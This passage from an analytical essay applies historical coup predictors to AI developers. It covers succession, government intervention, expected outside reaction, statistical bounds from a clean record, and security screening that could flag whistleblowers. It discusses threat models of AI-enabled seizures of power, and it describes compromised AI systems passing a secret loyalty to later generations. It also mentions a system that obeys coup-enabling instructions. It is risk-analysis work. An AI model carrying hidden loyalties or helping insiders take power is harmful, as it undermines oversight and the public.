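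AI might raise the stakes of choosing a leader. Davidson and colleagues argue that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to protect their position. If insiders came to believe this, the last choice of leader before AI became decisive would matter far more than earlier choices. A term limit like Mexico's would do less to reassure the losers if a president could use AI to stay in office.

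This concern applies most clearly to heads of state nearing a term limit, who already have armed forces. The useful things to observe about company leaders are their terms of office, who appoints their successors, and whether they can change either.

### Invitations from outside

Egypt's protesters could appeal to an army that was able to remove the president. A similar appeal to an AI developer's executives would give the executives neither troops nor legitimacy.

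People are more likely to call on a government to take control of a developer. Some intervention may be justified, and Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. But officials could use a popular demand for safety to get exclusive access to powerful AI. Egypt's Tamarod movement had no way to make the generals keep to its terms. A statute that courts can enforce would be a better protection, so observers should check whether emergency powers over AI have limits and an end date.

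### Contagion

The evidence that coups spread between countries is weak, so it gives little reason to expect one AI-enabled coup to lead to others. The first might be an exception, because nobody knows whether an AI-enabled coup would work, and other insiders would learn a great deal from a success.

Developers could also have trouble at about the same time without copying one another. If several reached the same dangerous capability within months of each other, their leaders would face similar temptations. Trouble at one developer is therefore a reason to check whether others have the same capability, but not evidence of contagion.

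### Expected outside reaction

Sanctions deter plotters who expect them and have something to lose. A company's leaders have good reason to expect their own government to react, as an order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by withdrawing both models from every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

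The government cited national security authorities. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that if recalling a model for such a narrow weakness became the industry standard, nearly all new releases would halt. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls.

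The order cut off customers within hours, but only because the company obeyed. Company leaders already attempting a coup would not obey, so the government would have to take over or disconnect the data centres. The order also did not apply to American employees, so it did not prevent a small group of American insiders from keeping the models, and a coup would require such a group.

Officials who control the government have less to fear from it. Courts, legislatures and other states could still react, but a head of state who expects to control the courts may not fear them. For any insider, the practical indicators are who can physically cut off a system and how quickly.

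### Verdicts

The table summarizes how far each predictor's conditions hold. The overall verdict is a judgement about mechanisms, not a measured effect.

| Predictor | Staff | Leaders | State officials | What to observe | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | No | Weakly | Yes | Whether participants keep their access | Partly |
| Economic stress | No | Weakly | Weakly | Cash reserves, missed payments | No |
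| Professional grievance | Partly | Weakly | Yes | Resignations, unanswered complaints | Partly |
| Personal control | No | Partly | Yes | Voting rights, control of appointments and security | Partly |
| Broken power-sharing | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Vacant seats, removal rules, access to reports | Yes |
| Succession | No | Partly | Yes | Terms of office, power to change the heir | Partly |
| Outside invitation | No | No | Yes | Emergency powers without limits | Partly |
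| Contagion | No | No | No | The same new capability at several developers | No |
| Expected outside reaction | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Who can cut off a system, and how fast | Yes |

### What five years without a seizure of power can prove

The record of AI developers is too short to test these verdicts. Suppose that seven companies have each built frontier systems for five years, or 35 developer-years in total, and that none of their insiders has used AI to seize power. If the probability of a seizure is *p* per developer per year, the chance of a record with no events is (1 − *p*)³⁵. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

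*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082.

The yearly rate could therefore be from zero to about 8 percent per developer. The rate of successful coups has been about 2 percent per country-year. Even if seizures of power were as common at AI developers, the chance of having seen none so far would be about 49 percent. Seven developers would need to go about 21 years without a seizure of power to bring the upper bound below 2 percent.

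This calculation assumes that every developer has the same risk each year, that events at different developers are independent, and that any seizure would have been noticed. The bound also depends on how many developers we choose to count. Counting ten would lower it to just under 6 percent.

The most doubtful assumption is that the early years are informative. The AI systems of five years ago could not have helped anyone take over a country, so the clean record from those years is like a lack of coups in a country without an army. If only the latest year counts, there are seven developer-years and the upper bound rises to 35 percent. If even current systems could not help with a takeover, the record contains no evidence about the risk from later ones.

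Testing a predictor is harder still, because researchers would have to compare developers that had an event with developers that did not. A single event would reveal little, because the developer might have a powerful founder, unhappy staff and a recent change of leadership all at once, and nobody could tell which had mattered.

### The case for watching staff

One engineer with the right access might be able to do great harm without accomplices. Davidson and colleagues warn that a few compromised AI systems could pass a secret loyalty to a whole AI workforce, because each generation of systems would help build the next. They recommend strong security to prevent this and to stop people from using versions of a system that lack its safeguards.

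Developers would be negligent to rely on trust alone. Background checks, records of who copies what, and a second person's approval for sensitive changes are reasonable precautions. They could also stop spies and thieves, who are a danger even if nobody plans a coup.

### How a grievance indicator could flag whistleblowers

Screening becomes dangerous when it treats discontent as a sign of disloyalty. In a hypothetical example, two of a developer's 2,000 employees would misuse its systems, and another 100 have complained about safety. If an indicator flags those two and half of the people who complained, 50 of the 52 people flagged have no intention of misusing anything.

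These errors are worse than random ones because the critics may be the ones who would expose a leader's plot. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, engineers want an AI system to have ethical limits beyond obeying the law. Management overrules them, arguing that the limits would hurt productivity, and the system later complies with instructions that could enable a coup. A grievance indicator would have flagged the engineers and missed the managers.

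The OpenAI dispute raises the same concern whichever side is right. Any developer has to protect confidential information, and OpenAI says it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust. But the dismissed researchers say communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If staff can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed, some will avoid them all, and the evaluator will hear fewer warnings. Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect confidential information with less harm to oversight.

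### When security measures protect the leader

A developer's security programme could coup-proof its chief executive. A security team that reports only to the chief executive, as the KGB did to Khrushchev, could monitor researchers and directors but leave the chief executive unmonitored.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues say that a developer's security should also be robust against its senior executives. Executives would need a second person's approval like anyone else, and the board or an outside auditor would see the same records as the chief executive. Monitoring actions instead of opinions would also help. An alert for copying a model would apply equally to a thief and an executive, and would not be triggered by an employee signing a critical letter. It could miss someone who behaved normally until the last moment, so it makes sense to keep background checks as well.

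Screening by nationality is a poor substitute. It may reduce foreign spying, which seems closer to the June directive's purpose, but the people best placed to seize power in a country are usually its own citizens. It could also create the grievance it is meant to guard against, as ethnic recruitment did in some African armies. Foreign researchers who lost access to systems they had helped build would share a grievance, although they could leave for a competitor.

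Leaders have some reason to accept limits on themselves. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful people would want strong protections if they did not know who would end up in a position to seize power. That argument is least persuasive to a leader who is well ahead of every rival, so developers and governments should agree on the limits before anyone has such a lead.
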